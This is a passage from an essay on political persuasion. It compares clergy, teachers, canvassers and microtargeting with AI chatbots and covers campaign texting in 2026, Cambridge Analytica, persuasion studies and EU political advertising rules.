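Parliament kept the offence anyway in the Elections Act 2022, which rewrote the definition of undue influence to include causing someone spiritual injury, or placing "undue spiritual pressure" on them, to affect their vote. The new wording does not define how much pressure is undue. According to Law & Religion UK's *"Spiritual influence" and elections* (2024), it also does not cover local elections in Scotland and Wales, where the older definition remains.

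### The American tax rule

American law concentrates on a church's tax status. The Johnson Amendment bars charities and churches that are exempt from federal income tax from campaigning for or against candidates. Under guidance from 2007, a minister breaks the rule by endorsing a candidate at an official church function, in a church publication or with church resources. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement of Prohibition on Political Campaign* (2026) explains the usual defence, that Congress may decline to subsidise political speech without suppressing it. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has seldom enforced the rule. In 2008, ministers at more than thirty churches preached about candidates to provoke a test case. The IRS investigated one church and soon dropped the matter.

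In July 2025 the IRS and the two Texas churches and two religious groups suing it asked a court to approve a settlement. Their *Joint Motion for Entry of Consent Judgment* (2025) argued that a house of worship does not intervene in a campaign when it speaks to its own congregation, in good faith, through its usual channels and in connection with services. They said such speech no more intervenes in a campaign "than does a family discussion concerning candidates".

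The comparison between families and congregations is only partly convincing. Relatives interrupt each other at dinner, while a congregation usually hears a sermon in silence from someone with religious authority. But in both settings, listeners know the speaker and where his loyalties lie, and they will see him again soon. A company's chatbot has no such relationship with its users, so a developer whose model endorsed candidates could not rely on this argument.

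A federal judge in Texas dismissed the case on 31 March 2026 without ruling on the argument, holding that two statutes kept him from approving a settlement that would affect tax collection. The churches appealed, and in September the Justice Department backed them. The Christian Century's *DOJ asks appeals court to allow churches to endorse political candidates* reports the department's argument that enforcing the ban against such speech would violate the "church autonomy doctrine", which limits the courts' involvement in religious affairs. The appeal concerns only whether the judge should have dismissed the case, as da Silva (2026) explains in *DOJ Asks Fifth Circuit to Revive NRB's Johnson Amendment Case*. The government promised new guidance in April, and Nonprofit Law Blog's *Treasury and IRS 2026-2027 Priority Guidance Plan* (2026) shows it still listed as a project at the end of September.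 The amendment is therefore still law, but Hamill (2026) writes in *Who Has Standing to Challenge the Johnson Amendment?* that the IRS is not litigating such cases. Christianity Daily's *Megachurch Pastor's Political Endorsements Renew Debate Over Johnson Amendment* (2026) describes a pastor in New Mexico who backed two Republicans in the November midterms.

The English judge treated believers' trust in their clergy as a reason for suspicion, while the IRS treated it as a reason not to intervene. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because the English rule protects voters' freedom and the IRS rule determines which speech taxpayers subsidise. An American church could therefore keep its tax exemption and still put unfair pressure on its members.

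### Five conditions

Five conditions explain most of the trust that people place in teachers and clergy, and most of the cases in which they withdraw it.

A teacher has a duty to serve the pupil's education and a priest the believer's spiritual good, so a parent or parishioner who complains has a standard to appeal to. Some AI developers publish rules for how their models should behave, which is a start, but they write and interpret those rules themselves. A head teacher, by contrast, cannot amend section 407 of the Education Act 1996, because Parliament wrote it.

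There are also many independent teachers and clergy, which limits the influence of any one of them. A pupil who dislikes one teacher's politics will have a dozen others before leaving school, and Tower Hamlets had some 45 mosques. This protection fails when teachers or clergy act together, as when the Bishop of Meath invoked the unanimous authority of the Irish hierarchy and the 101 imams signed a single letter. One model conducts all of a chatbot's conversations, so this protection is missing from the outset. Competing models restore some independence if people use more than one.

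Other people can see much of what teachers and clergy do. Parents read homework, colleagues hear complaints, and a congregation hears the same sermon and can argue about it afterwards. A chatbot user usually reads the answer alone. The company that runs the chatbot may keep a record, but it is also the party that most needs oversight.

Chatbots do best on freedom to leave. An adult can stop using one at any time, which is much easier than leaving a sisterhood. Leaving is harder for someone who is attached to a companion chatbot or whose employer has built the system into her job. Leaving also does not undo what has already happened. Allcard left the sisterhood years before she asked for her money back, and The Spectator reported that her first Catholic director had talked her out of asking earlier.

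Finally, teachers and clergy answer personally for what they say. A teacher who bullies pupils into a political view has to face their parents and can lose her job. The imams put their names to the letter. A model has no job or reputation to lose, so responsibility has to fall on a company whose staff probably never saw the conversation. Election law offers one way to deal with this problem. When the courts overturned the Irish elections and Rahman's, the candidate who had benefited lost office, whatever happened to the clergy. A similar rule could penalise a campaign that paid a chatbot's operator to make the chatbot favour it.

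People do not insist that teachers and clergy meet all five conditions. Schoolchildren cannot leave, so the law requires balanced teaching. Nobody oversees what a priest says in confession, which is probably the closest human equivalent to a private chat with a chatbot, but the priest has strict duties and the penitent can go to another priest or to none. A chatbot likewise need not meet every condition, as long as something makes up for the ones it fails. At present it clearly meets only the freedom to leave, and some users do not have even that freedom.

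### Whether a chatbot has that much authority

Developers can reply that this comparison demands too much of them. A chatbot cannot give a student detention or a failing grade, or refuse anyone communion. Users contradict it, mock it and ask it to try again, and few think disobeying it is a sin. If the five conditions are meant to control great authority, a source with little authority should not have to meet them in full.

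The reply is right about the power to punish, and it explains why Fitzgerald's ban on threats has little to do with chatbots. But punishment was only part of what worried the courts. One of the Meath judges listed Irish Catholics' belief in their clergy's teaching, their trust in the clergy's guidance, and the sanctity they saw in the office. A chatbot has no sanctity, but users can believe what it tells them and trust its guidance. A user who has had forty correct answers about her tax return, her boiler and her daughter's rash has a reason to believe the next one, about the tram, even though the earlier answers are no evidence that the model is fair about politics.

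Authority also differs from one listener to another, as *Allcard* and *Erlam* both assumed. The same chatbot may be a search engine to one resident and the main confidant of her neighbour, and the reply is much stronger in the first case. The reply also gets weaker as chatbots improve, because developers are trying to build systems that people can rely on. A company that advertises its chatbot as a trusted adviser cannot reasonably say, after the chatbot has favoured one side in an election, that nobody should have taken it seriously.

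## Canvassers at the door and AI campaign texts

Like Albert Ohralik, a political canvasser arrives uninvited, talks to one person at a time, adapts to what she hears, and has no opponent beside her. Yet most people regard canvassing as a healthy part of democracy, and American courts protect it more firmly than they protect selling. The reasons for this help identify what a campaign gives up when it hands the conversation to a machine.

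### The right to knock

Thelma Martin, a Jehovah's Witness, rang doorbells in Struthers, Ohio, to hand out leaflets for a religious meeting. The city fined her $10 under an ordinance that banned calling residents to the door to give them handbills. The city had a serious reason for the ban, because Struthers was a steel town where many people worked nights and slept by day. In *Martin v. City of Struthers* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the householder who took Martin's leaflet was more irritated than pleased. But the justices struck the ordinance down, by five votes to four according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, because it let the city decide for every resident whether to receive a visitor. A householder who wants no callers can say so, and the city may punish anyone who ignores her. Justice Hugo Black added that door-to-door leafleting was essential to the "poorly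 financed causes of little people".

Almost sixty years later the village of Stratton, also in Ohio, tried a milder rule. Anyone who wanted to promote a "cause" on private property first had to get a permit from the mayor's office. The permit was free and apparently went to anyone who filled in a form with their name, their organisation and the houses they planned to visit. Only one justice voted to uphold the rule in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Watchtower Bible & Tract Society of New York v. Village of Stratton* (2002). The majority thought it offensive to a free society to make a citizen notify the government before talking to her neighbours. A permit rule would silence people who support an unpopular cause anonymously, and people whose religion or principles forbid them to ask permission. It would also stop someone who decides on a Saturday to cross the street and urge a neighbour to vote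 against the mayor. Residents could already register to refuse callers, and 32 of the 278 had done so. One of the 32 had made exceptions for 17 of the 19 listed kinds of caller, all but Jehovah's Witnesses and political candidates.

The majority suggested that a permit rule limited to sales and fundraising might have survived. In 1951 the U.S. Supreme Court had let Alexandria, Louisiana, bar uninvited door-to-door sellers of magazine subscriptions. People promoting a cause therefore have a stronger claim to knock on doors than people selling a product.

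Two features of canvassing explain why this is more than a preference for politics. The householder can freely shut the door, and if she stays to talk, she still has weeks to think before she votes, whereas Wanda Lou Holbert had agreed to a contract by the end of one conversation. Nearly anyone with a free evening can also canvass, so the other side can visit the same house the next day. Neither feature guarantees that a canvasser is honest, and the Court did not claim that they do.

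### Deep canvassing

The right to canvass does not depend on whether canvassing works, and ordinary canvassing seldom does. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, nine of them their own. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Effects appeared only in unusual circumstances, such as when a campaign contacted people long before election day, and those early effects faded.

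Deep canvassing is a slower kind of conversation that usually aims to change how people see an issue or a group. In 2014 the journal *Science* published an early study of the method, by Michael LaCour and Donald Green, in which a short talk with a canvasser from the Los Angeles LGBT Center seemed to change views of gay marriage permanently. Broockman and Kalla tried to repeat the study and found problems with it, and *Science* retracted it in May 2015. LaCour admitted to falsifying some details, according to Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016), and told critics that the original data no longer existed, according to PBS.

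Broockman and Kalla (2016) then tested the method properly, with the same organisation and a South Florida group called SAVE. Miami-Dade County had just passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination, and the groups feared a backlash. A canvasser asked for the voter on her list and introduced herself as a SAVE volunteer. She explained that the voter might have to decide whether to repeal the law, asked what he thought and why, and showed him a video with arguments on both sides. She then asked him to describe a time when other people had judged him for being different, listened, and encouraged him to see how his experience resembled what transgender people go through. At the end she asked whether the conversation had changed his mind, and how. The conversation took about ten minutes.

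To measure the effect, the researchers recruited 1,825 registered voters for what looked like an unrelated online survey. They assigned half to this conversation and half to one about recycling. Of these voters, 501 came to the door and met one of 56 canvassers, and the researchers surveyed them again at intervals from three days to three months. Voters who had the conversation about transgender people rated them about 10 points more warmly, on a 0–100 scale, than voters who had talked about recycling. By comparison, Americans' ratings of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The difference between the two groups was still there after three months, among both Republicans and Democrats, and whether or not the canvasser was transgender.

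The evidence about the law is weaker. The two groups supported it equally in the first two follow-up surveys. A gap in support of 0.36 points, on a scale from −3 to +3, appeared only at six weeks, when the researchers added a definition of "transgender" to the question. Before that survey, they had registered their reason for the change, which was that they suspected many people did not know the word. The gap persisted after voters watched an advertisement attacking similar laws. It is unusual for the effect of a political message to persist after people see an opposing one.

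The Miami trial could not show which part of the conversation mattered. Kalla and Broockman's *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (2019) reports three trials in seven American locations, in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters. In the first, some canvassers gave arguments for including unauthorised immigrants, while others also exchanged personal stories with voters and listened without judging. The arguments alone had no detectable effect. Conversations that included stories and listening improved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months, enough to move someone from the median to about the 53rd percentile. A second trial, about transgender people, found an effect of the same size, and a third, by telephone, found an effect half as large.

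One version of the second trial also worked when canvassers only passed on other people's stories from a video, so voters did not need to recall being judged themselves. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) later separated three ways of using stories and found support for "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experience of someone in the other group. Conversation alone is less reliable. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Santoro and Broockman (2022) argue that when supporters of opposing parties talk, they come to dislike each other less mainly if they avoid the subjects they disagree about, and that the effect usually fades.

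### Respect or technique

Kalla and Broockman's explanation of why the method works is slightly awkward for its admirers. People resist persuasion, they suggest, because giving way means admitting a mistake and feeling open to manipulation. A story puts them less on guard than an argument does, because it seems less manipulative and is harder to dispute, and it can make listeners less critical. A canvasser who listens without judgement lowers their guard further. If they are right, a volunteer who nods at a remark she finds repellent is using a technique that works partly because the voter does not treat her story as an attempt to change his mind. That is uncomfortably close to the hidden influence that Susser and colleagues call manipulation.

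Much of this worry does not apply to the Miami conversation. The canvasser said which group she came from and what decision was at stake, asked for the voter's opinion before giving hers, and played him the other side's case. The voter supplied part of the evidence from his own life and was free to say that it did not fit. Stories can also be reasons, since someone who has never met an unauthorised immigrant learns something relevant from hearing how one lives. If people had dismissed the arguments because they felt accused, removing the accusation may have let them think about the question for the first time.

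The trials cannot show which description is right, because they measured what people came to believe, not how they reasoned. A more practical test is whether the canvasser could explain her method to the voter and still have it work. She could probably tell him that she hopes to change his mind by hearing his story and telling him another, but she could less easily say that she had learned to look sympathetic whatever he told her.

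It also matters whether listening to voters changes the canvasser. Mark Pack's *Canvassing* quotes the summary of a 2021 study in which Kalla and Broockman followed activists whom campaigns had trained for long, two-way conversations with voters. The activists came to dislike supporters of the other party less, by enough to reverse more than a decade's growth in such hostility. They said they had started to see opponents as individuals. This does not mean that they changed their minds about policy, and Pack cautions that it was a single, early study from one country. But the result suggests that many canvassers were not just following a script, since people who only pretend to listen have little reason to change.

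### AI texts in the 2026 midterms

During the 2026 American midterm campaigns, some candidates and groups used chatbots to text with voters. Javaid (2026) reports in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that a person usually writes and sends the opening message, and the AI takes over when somebody replies. Convos, one of the companies selling this service, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and had signed up roughly fifty by July 2026. Convos aims to replace a block of text and a link with an open-ended exchange, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*.

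Ace Parsi, a Democrat with little chance of winning his race for Congress in West Virginia, uses AI chatbots to text voters, even though he dislikes AI and wants to block data centres that local people oppose. He told CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that choosing the chatbots was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign, and that he did it because he wanted voters to "feel seen and listened to". Deep canvassers want the same thing, but they actually listen to the voter, whereas a texting campaign can produce that feeling even if no one on its staff reads the replies.

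Most voters did not reply. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another vendor, told Javaid that 5 to 10% of people respond, and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. Campaigns and groups using such services gave lower response rates. One told CBS News that 1.7% of the voters it targeted had responded, and that 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, according to Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). Before Wisconsin's state Supreme Court election in April, a group called Defend Our Courts texted 1.1 million people on behalf of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports just over 10,000 replies, or about 0.9%.

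These reply rates don't show whether anyone changed their mind. Taylor won easily, but might have done so without the texts. Tadepalli takes the low figures as a sign that AI persuasion has so far done little outside experiments, where models have beaten even professional canvassers. Like Simon, Tadepalli attributes this to the difficulty of getting people's attention. That seems a fair reading for 2026, but the figures given to CBS News imply that for every 100,000 voters texted, between 170 and 340 kept texting with a campaign's software for an hour or more, and few volunteers will ever have that many long conversations.

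Voters could not always count on being told whether a person or software was answering them. By July, campaigns in North Dakota and California had to disclose a virtual assistant in their first message, and New Jersey was considering a disclosure rule for election information written by AI, Javaid reports. Utah required AI disclosure in political advertisements, according to Deseret News (2026), but there was no federal policy. The Wisconsin texts did call their sender a "virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions", but voters could learn little about its purpose from that label. Convos said that its assistant relied only on material from Defend Our Courts, so a voter who asked about the other candidate would get an answer from Taylor's side. A campaign should therefore disclose both that software is writing and which side it represents. Neither disclosure would conflict with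 the Court's main worry in *Watchtower*, which was about people who fear for their jobs or friendships if they are named, because a chatbot has no such fears.

Some of the sharpest objections came from people who sell campaign texting. Josh Justice, who runs Peerly, a platform volunteers use to text voters, told Javaid that using generative AI to talk to voters is unethical. He said a disclaimer would make it much better but would defeat the original purpose of such texting. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win works for progressive groups, fears that chatbots will give false information or that users will get them to say something horrific in the candidate's voice. Both men have a commercial interest in having people do the texting. But Santalucia, who sells the AI service, conceded that his clients avoid publicity partly because they can't tell how the public will react. This reluctance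 is a bad sign, because campaigns that are proud of their volunteers show them publicly.

The best defence comes from Tom Carroll, Convos' co-founder, who describes the chatbot in KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* as "just as much a tool for the voter", because anyone who has received a text can reply with a question at any point in the campaign. Voters can't do that with a leaflet or a canvasser who has left. The option to reply also brings an uninvited approach closer to the invited consultation described in the *Ohralik* footnote. The defence is weaker for voters whom the software keeps drawing back into conversation than for those who write in with a question.

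### How voters judge the practice

Voters disapprove of AI campaign outreach, at least when asked to imagine it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. They randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or to persuade, and whether the person would be talking to a human campaigner or an AI chatbot.

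In both countries, people judged AI outreach less acceptable, more threatening to their autonomy and less beneficial than human outreach. They also trusted the organisation behind it less and said they would be more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. Openly persuasive outreach was rated worse than informational outreach on the same five measures. It also made people in Britain less willing to take part, whereas the use of AI did not reduce willingness in either country. People may therefore agree to talk to a campaign's chatbot but think less of the campaign for offering it.

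Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people expect a political campaigner to have some conviction and want to be able to hold that person to account, and that a machine meets neither expectation. Their experiment fits this explanation but did not test it directly. It also measured whether people accept the practice, not whether they should. Respondents marked down human persuaders too, and the Stratton resident who would admit carol singers but not candidates would presumably have agreed with them. Unpopularity alone does not make a form of persuasion wrong, and it would not have justified Thelma Martin's fine.

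The findings are more damaging to campaigns that hide their use of AI. If people think less of an organisation for using AI, a campaign that lets voters believe a volunteer is writing gains trust it would lose by telling the truth. The deception is about something voters care about, even when every statement in the texts is accurate.

### What the volunteer brings

Apart from what she argues, a canvasser's presence is evidence that at least one person cares enough about the tram to give up an evening for it. Because each canvasser has only so many evenings, the number of doors a campaign can reach also depends roughly on how many people support it. Chatbots remove this limit, since a campaign with money and a list of phone numbers can hold a hundred thousand conversations without a single enthusiastic supporter.

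Campaigns had already weakened the connection by paying canvassers and buying advertisements. Black's argument about poorly financed causes supports Parsi, who could not have found enough volunteers to answer every voter in his district. But his opponent can use the same software, and so can groups with far more to spend. Supporters' time is the one advantage a popular cause with no money has over a rich one, and automation makes that time less valuable.

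A canvasser's limited time also restrains her. If she keeps a reluctant voter talking for an hour, she loses the hour too, so she has a reason to thank him and move on. Santalucia said that some people talk to his company's agent for hours. Those conversations use almost none of the campaign's resources, though they may take up a lonely person's whole evening.

The voter's influence on the speaker is the hardest thing to replace. A volunteer who hears an objection to the tram might begin to doubt it herself. Defenders of AI texting can argue that it carries voters' views back to the campaign better than canvassers do. Santalucia claims to be "listening at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before", and a candidate who reads a summary of 20,000 conversations may learn more than one who hears from a few volunteers. The value of those views depends on how the campaign uses them. Javaid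 reports that the companies use what voters say to shape later messages, so an objection to the tram may lead to a better reply without changing the policy.

Deep canvassing shows that a method's effectiveness doesn't always depend on how well it respects voters. Since other people's stories from a video worked, a chatbot might well achieve a similar change by passing on true stories and asking patient questions, though it could not honestly tell a story about its own life. A campaign could repair some of the other losses by saying plainly what the chatbot is for, naming a staff member who is responsible for it, and letting voters reach that person. The chatbot would still have no stake in the result, while the volunteer will pay the same forty dollars a year for the tram as everyone else.

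## Cambridge Analytica and political microtargeting

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, claimed that it could use data, rather than a canvasser's questions, to learn what each voter cared about and send him a message suited to his personality. This is a form of microtargeting, the use of personal data to send different political messages to small groups or individuals. People who worry about persuasive chatbots often cite the 2018 scandal over the firm, but the scandal combined several separate complaints, and some of what the public heard was wrong.

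### A quiz and 87 million people

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, gave its final account of the affair in a letter to Parliament in October 2020. The data came from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, whose Facebook app included a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used the app and gave it access to their Facebook data, and it also collected data about their friends, unless those friends had restricted this in their privacy settings. Facebook estimated that the app had gathered data on up to 87 million people. In Britain, it had 1,040 users and collected data on at least a million people. Kogan compared users' quiz results with the pages they had "liked" on Facebook, which let him estimate the personalities of friends who had not taken the quiz.

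In May 2014 Kogan asked Facebook to extend his access for research. Facebook refused but left the app running through a grace period. In June his company agreed to sell the app's data, or estimates based on it, to SCL Elections, which mostly traded as Cambridge Analytica. SCL eventually received data on about 30 million American voters and added it to voter files and consumer records from commercial brokers.

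Most people first heard of Cambridge Analytica's work in March 2018, when a former employee, Christopher Wylie, described it to the journalist Carole Cadwalladr. According to *Is the Use of Personality Based Psychometrics by Cambridge Analytical Psychological Science's “Nuclear Bomb” Moment?*, Cadwalladr's article in the *Guardian* described psychological profiles of 230 million Americans. The firm closed that May. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, fined Facebook £500,000, which Facebook paid in 2019 after settling its appeal. SCL Elections was fined £18,000 for failing to comply with an ICO order, and its director, Alexander Nix, was banned from running companies for seven years. The largest penalty came from the US Federal Trade Commission, which fined Facebook $5 billion in July 2019 for deceiving users about their control over their personal information.

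ICO staff went through 31 servers, 42 computers and more than 300,000 documents to work out what the firm had done. The firm had claimed in its marketing to have over 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. A 2015 list of its holdings included ten items of psychological data on each of 30 million people. Its analysts mostly used standard methods and freely available software. Their predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data had not been used to build the models. Some of the firm's staff doubted what its leaders said in public.

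The ICO also found that the firm had not taken part in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, apart from some early work on UK Independence Party membership data. Researchers still repeat the claim that it did. For example, Simchon and colleagues' *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) describes the firm as involved in the Vote Leave campaign.

The ICO showed that the firm's sales pitch is poor evidence of its power, but the letter does not prove that the firm's advertisements failed. The ICO could not tell from the digital evidence whether any particular campaign had used Kogan's data, and several senior figures refused to be interviewed. A former member of the parliamentary committee that had questioned the ICO complained in Byline Times (2020) that the letter was narrow and ignored newer evidence, such as a Channel 4 News report on the Trump campaign's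 attempts to deter African Americans from voting.

### Four complaints

The scandal combined four complaints, and most of them do not depend on whether the advertisements changed any votes.

Kogan took data about his app users' Facebook friends without asking those friends. Someone who reads a private diary wrongs its owner even if the diary turns out to be dull, and Kogan wronged the friends in the same way even if their data was useless. Their complaint has little to do with persuasion, since Kogan would have wronged them equally by using the data to sell shoes.

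Targeted messages can exploit people's psychological traits. Simchon and colleagues quote a British parliamentary inquiry's objection to targeting that plays "to the fears and the prejudices of people". But fitting a message to a trait does not always exploit it. An advertisement that offers a shy person a quiet evening hardly wrongs her, while one that offers a casino bonus to someone with the traits of a problem gambler does wrong him. Most of the harm here depends on the targeting working. If it never worked, the gambler would keep his money. The casino would still be at fault for trying to manipulate him, but the attempt would do him little harm.

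Campaigns can also use targeting to make different promises to different voters. Suppose the tram campaign tells drivers that no traffic lane will be lost, and tells cyclists that one lane will become a cycle path. It will have to break one of these promises, even if neither changed anyone's vote. Telling drivers about journey times and cyclists about clean air is much less troubling, because both statements can be true. Politicians made incompatible promises long before Facebook, but a reporter who heard both could expose the contradiction.

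Hiding the messages removes that risk. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency, posing as an African-American group, bought a Facebook advertisement that told readers "Don't go to vote". In *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) examined how common such messages were, using software that recorded the advertisements about 13,500 volunteers saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election. They identified 59,771 voter suppression advertisements, all from sponsors that had not reported their campaigning to the federal election or tax authorities. Non-white voters in contested states saw more than their share. The researchers defined voter suppression broadly, including attacks on a candidate from the voter's own side.

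People who saw one of these advertisements were 1.86 percentage points less likely to vote than similar people who did not. But the study was observational, and the gap was no longer statistically significant when Kim and colleagues compared those who saw the advertisements with people who had seen only other political advertisements. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) ran a large field experiment on digital advertising in a presidential election and concluded that even big campaigns probably have modest effects on turnout.

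Opponents lose little by missing hidden advertisements that influence nobody, but the public cannot tell whether the advertisements influence anyone without seeing them. Seeing these advertisements took thousands of volunteers with special software. A group that secretly tells black voters to stay at home is also accountable for doing so, whether or not they listen.

### How much targeting adds

The best-known evidence for psychological targeting comes from three Facebook campaigns that Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) describe in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected them by a single "like" associated with a trait. Liking the science-fiction series *Stargate*, for example, suggested introversion. In the largest campaign, about 3.1 million women saw advertisements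 for a British beauty retailer, designed for either extraverts or introverts. Women whose advertisement matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something (about 15 purchases per 100,000 women instead of 10), but no more likely to click. Matching also produced 1.31 times as many installations of a crossword app. For a puzzle game aimed at introverts, a gentler slogan raised installations from 0.32% to 0.37% of the people reached.

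Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that these campaigns were not true experiments, because Facebook's software decided who saw each advertisement. The software looks for people likely to respond, so those who saw matching advertisements may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the match. Delivery was uneven among people whose likes suggested that they preferred the familiar, with one crossword advertisement reaching 18,210 of them and the other 8,926. Matz and colleagues replied that the software was very unlikely to explain their results. The objection leaves open whether matching has an effect, but it makes the reported effect sizes hard to trust.

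Those campaigns sold make-up and games, but in 2023 Ben Tappin and colleagues tested political messages, using random assignment. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, more than 23,000 people first watched one of many video advertisements, or read only basic information, about either an immigration bill or a universal basic income. The researchers used the results to train a model to predict which advertisement would work best on which kind of person. They then showed more than 5,000 new participants either the advertisement the model chose for them, the one that had done best overall, one picked at random, or only the basic information.

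The targeted advertisements were up to 70% more persuasive than the best single advertisement, although the benefit differed considerably between the two policies. Targeting by one characteristic, such as party, worked as well as targeting by several. A campaign could target by party using a list of its rival's registered supporters, without a personality quiz. David Rand, one of the researchers, said targeting is harder in real politics than in commerce because a campaign seldom learns whose mind it changed, whereas a shop learns who bought its product.

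In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested messages written by GPT-4, then the strongest publicly available model but now long out of date. Participants gave details such as their age, education and party, and the model wrote each of them a short message on one of four political issues. Compared with a control group, messages tailored to the reader raised support for the position by 4.83 percentage points, generic messages by 6.20, and messages tailored to the wrong kind of person by 3.12. The difference between the tailored and generic messages could have been due to chance, and using up to nine personal details worked no better than using one. The researchers suggested that the model might have relied on stereotypes that put readers off.

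In contrast, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles had more influence than messages without personalisation, across four studies with 1,788 participants in total. The model had different information in the two papers, and a personality profile may reveal more about what moves a person than demographic details do. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts said that they had never concluded that personalisation was ineffective, and that they expected other experiments to find an advantage. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, an early study of conversations with AI, found no clear gain from tailoring, which was similar to their own result.

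A campaign therefore probably gains something by choosing the right message for a broad group, but little evidence suggests that a detailed profile adds much more. This weakens the complaint about exploiting traits, at least for written messages and advertisements, but barely affects the other three complaints.

### The voter nobody else talks to

Elizabeth Denham, who led the ICO's investigation as Information Commissioner, called digital campaign methods "positive developments" in the same letter to Parliament, because they let parties reach groups that traditional campaigning misses, as long as people can trust how parties use their data. The tram campaign could use these methods to tell wheelchair users that every platform will be level with the doors. That message would be irrelevant to most people passing a billboard, so a campaign limited to billboards would probably talk about commuting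 times and leave wheelchair users unsure about the platforms. Targeting is also cheap, which matters to causes with little money.

One reply is that campaigns can also use targeting to pass voters over. SCL's files scored people on how often they voted. A party could use such a score to find citizens whom politicians ignore, but it could equally use it to save money by ignoring them too. The voter suppression advertisements of 2016 also reached people whom campaigns often neglect, and some of the advertisements urged them not to vote.

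Campaigns have also used the defence to justify more than it supports. Reaching neglected voters is a good reason to allow targeting, but not to allow secret targeting. Wheelchair users who hear about level platforms would benefit just as much if everyone else could look the message up, and the campaign can reach them without guessing at their anxieties from the pages they like.

### Ad libraries and the European rules

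Facebook and other platforms responded to the scandals of 2016 with ad libraries, public databases of political advertisements and their sponsors. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta, Facebook's parent company, says that it has offered such tools since 2018 and makes political advertisers prove who they are. A library lets a reporter once again compare what a campaign told drivers with what it told cyclists, but it does much less to address how the campaign got its data.

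The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) goes further, and has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Political advertisements must carry a clear label and state who paid for them, how much they cost and, where relevant, how the sponsor targeted them. Online, advertisers may use personal data to target people only if those people provided it themselves and explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. The regulation forbids profiling based on especially sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion, ethnicity or health, even with consent. Kogan's method would break these rules, because the friends had neither provided the data nor agreed to its use. However, personality is not on the sensitive list, so a campaign with the right consent could still target extraverts and introverts with different advertisements.

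Labels may not protect people from microtargeting. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings on political advertisements matched to personality in three studies, and the matched advertisements were still more persuasive (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*). Labels are still useful to rivals and reporters, who can act on them even if the target does not.

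Meta and Google chose to leave the EU market for political advertising. Meta stopped carrying political, electoral and social issue advertisements there on 6 October 2025, blaming "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty. The journalist Ingo Dachwitz argued in *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD* (2026) that the companies had made a calculated decision to ban political advertising instead of obeying the new rules. The title means "With their ban, Meta and Google are helping the AfD", the far-right party Alternative for Germany.

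Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) supports part of this with figures. German parties and other political groups spent about €14 million on online advertisements in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The AfD accounted for 2.75% of political spending on the major platforms, while the Greens spent about ten times as much. Who Targets Me, which tracks online political advertising, thinks losing these advertisements probably helped shape the state election in Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026. But the figures don't measure the advertisements' effect. Kalla and Broockman's estimate that campaign advertising has about zero effect on general election votes is a reason to doubt that the loss mattered much, although the estimate comes from the United States.

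The platforms also fail to enforce their bans fully. Who Targets Me found that a few hundred advertisements mentioning German parties had got past the bans, though few came from official campaigns. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reported the same problem in Ireland, where Meta rejects such advertisements once someone points them out. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes systemic enforcement failures during Hungary's election in April.

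The EU opened its own public database as a pilot on 12 October 2026, a year after the rules took full effect. Advertisers can choose whether to use it. The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reports that the database's notices will cover sponsors, spending and whether the money came from outside the EU. On 4 November, Michael McGrath, the responsible commissioner, hosted a meeting on clarifying the rules and making them easier to follow, according to the European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026). As of late 2026, Europe has strict rules for political advertising, and two of the largest sellers no longer officially offer it there.

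### A chatbot's answer as an advertisement

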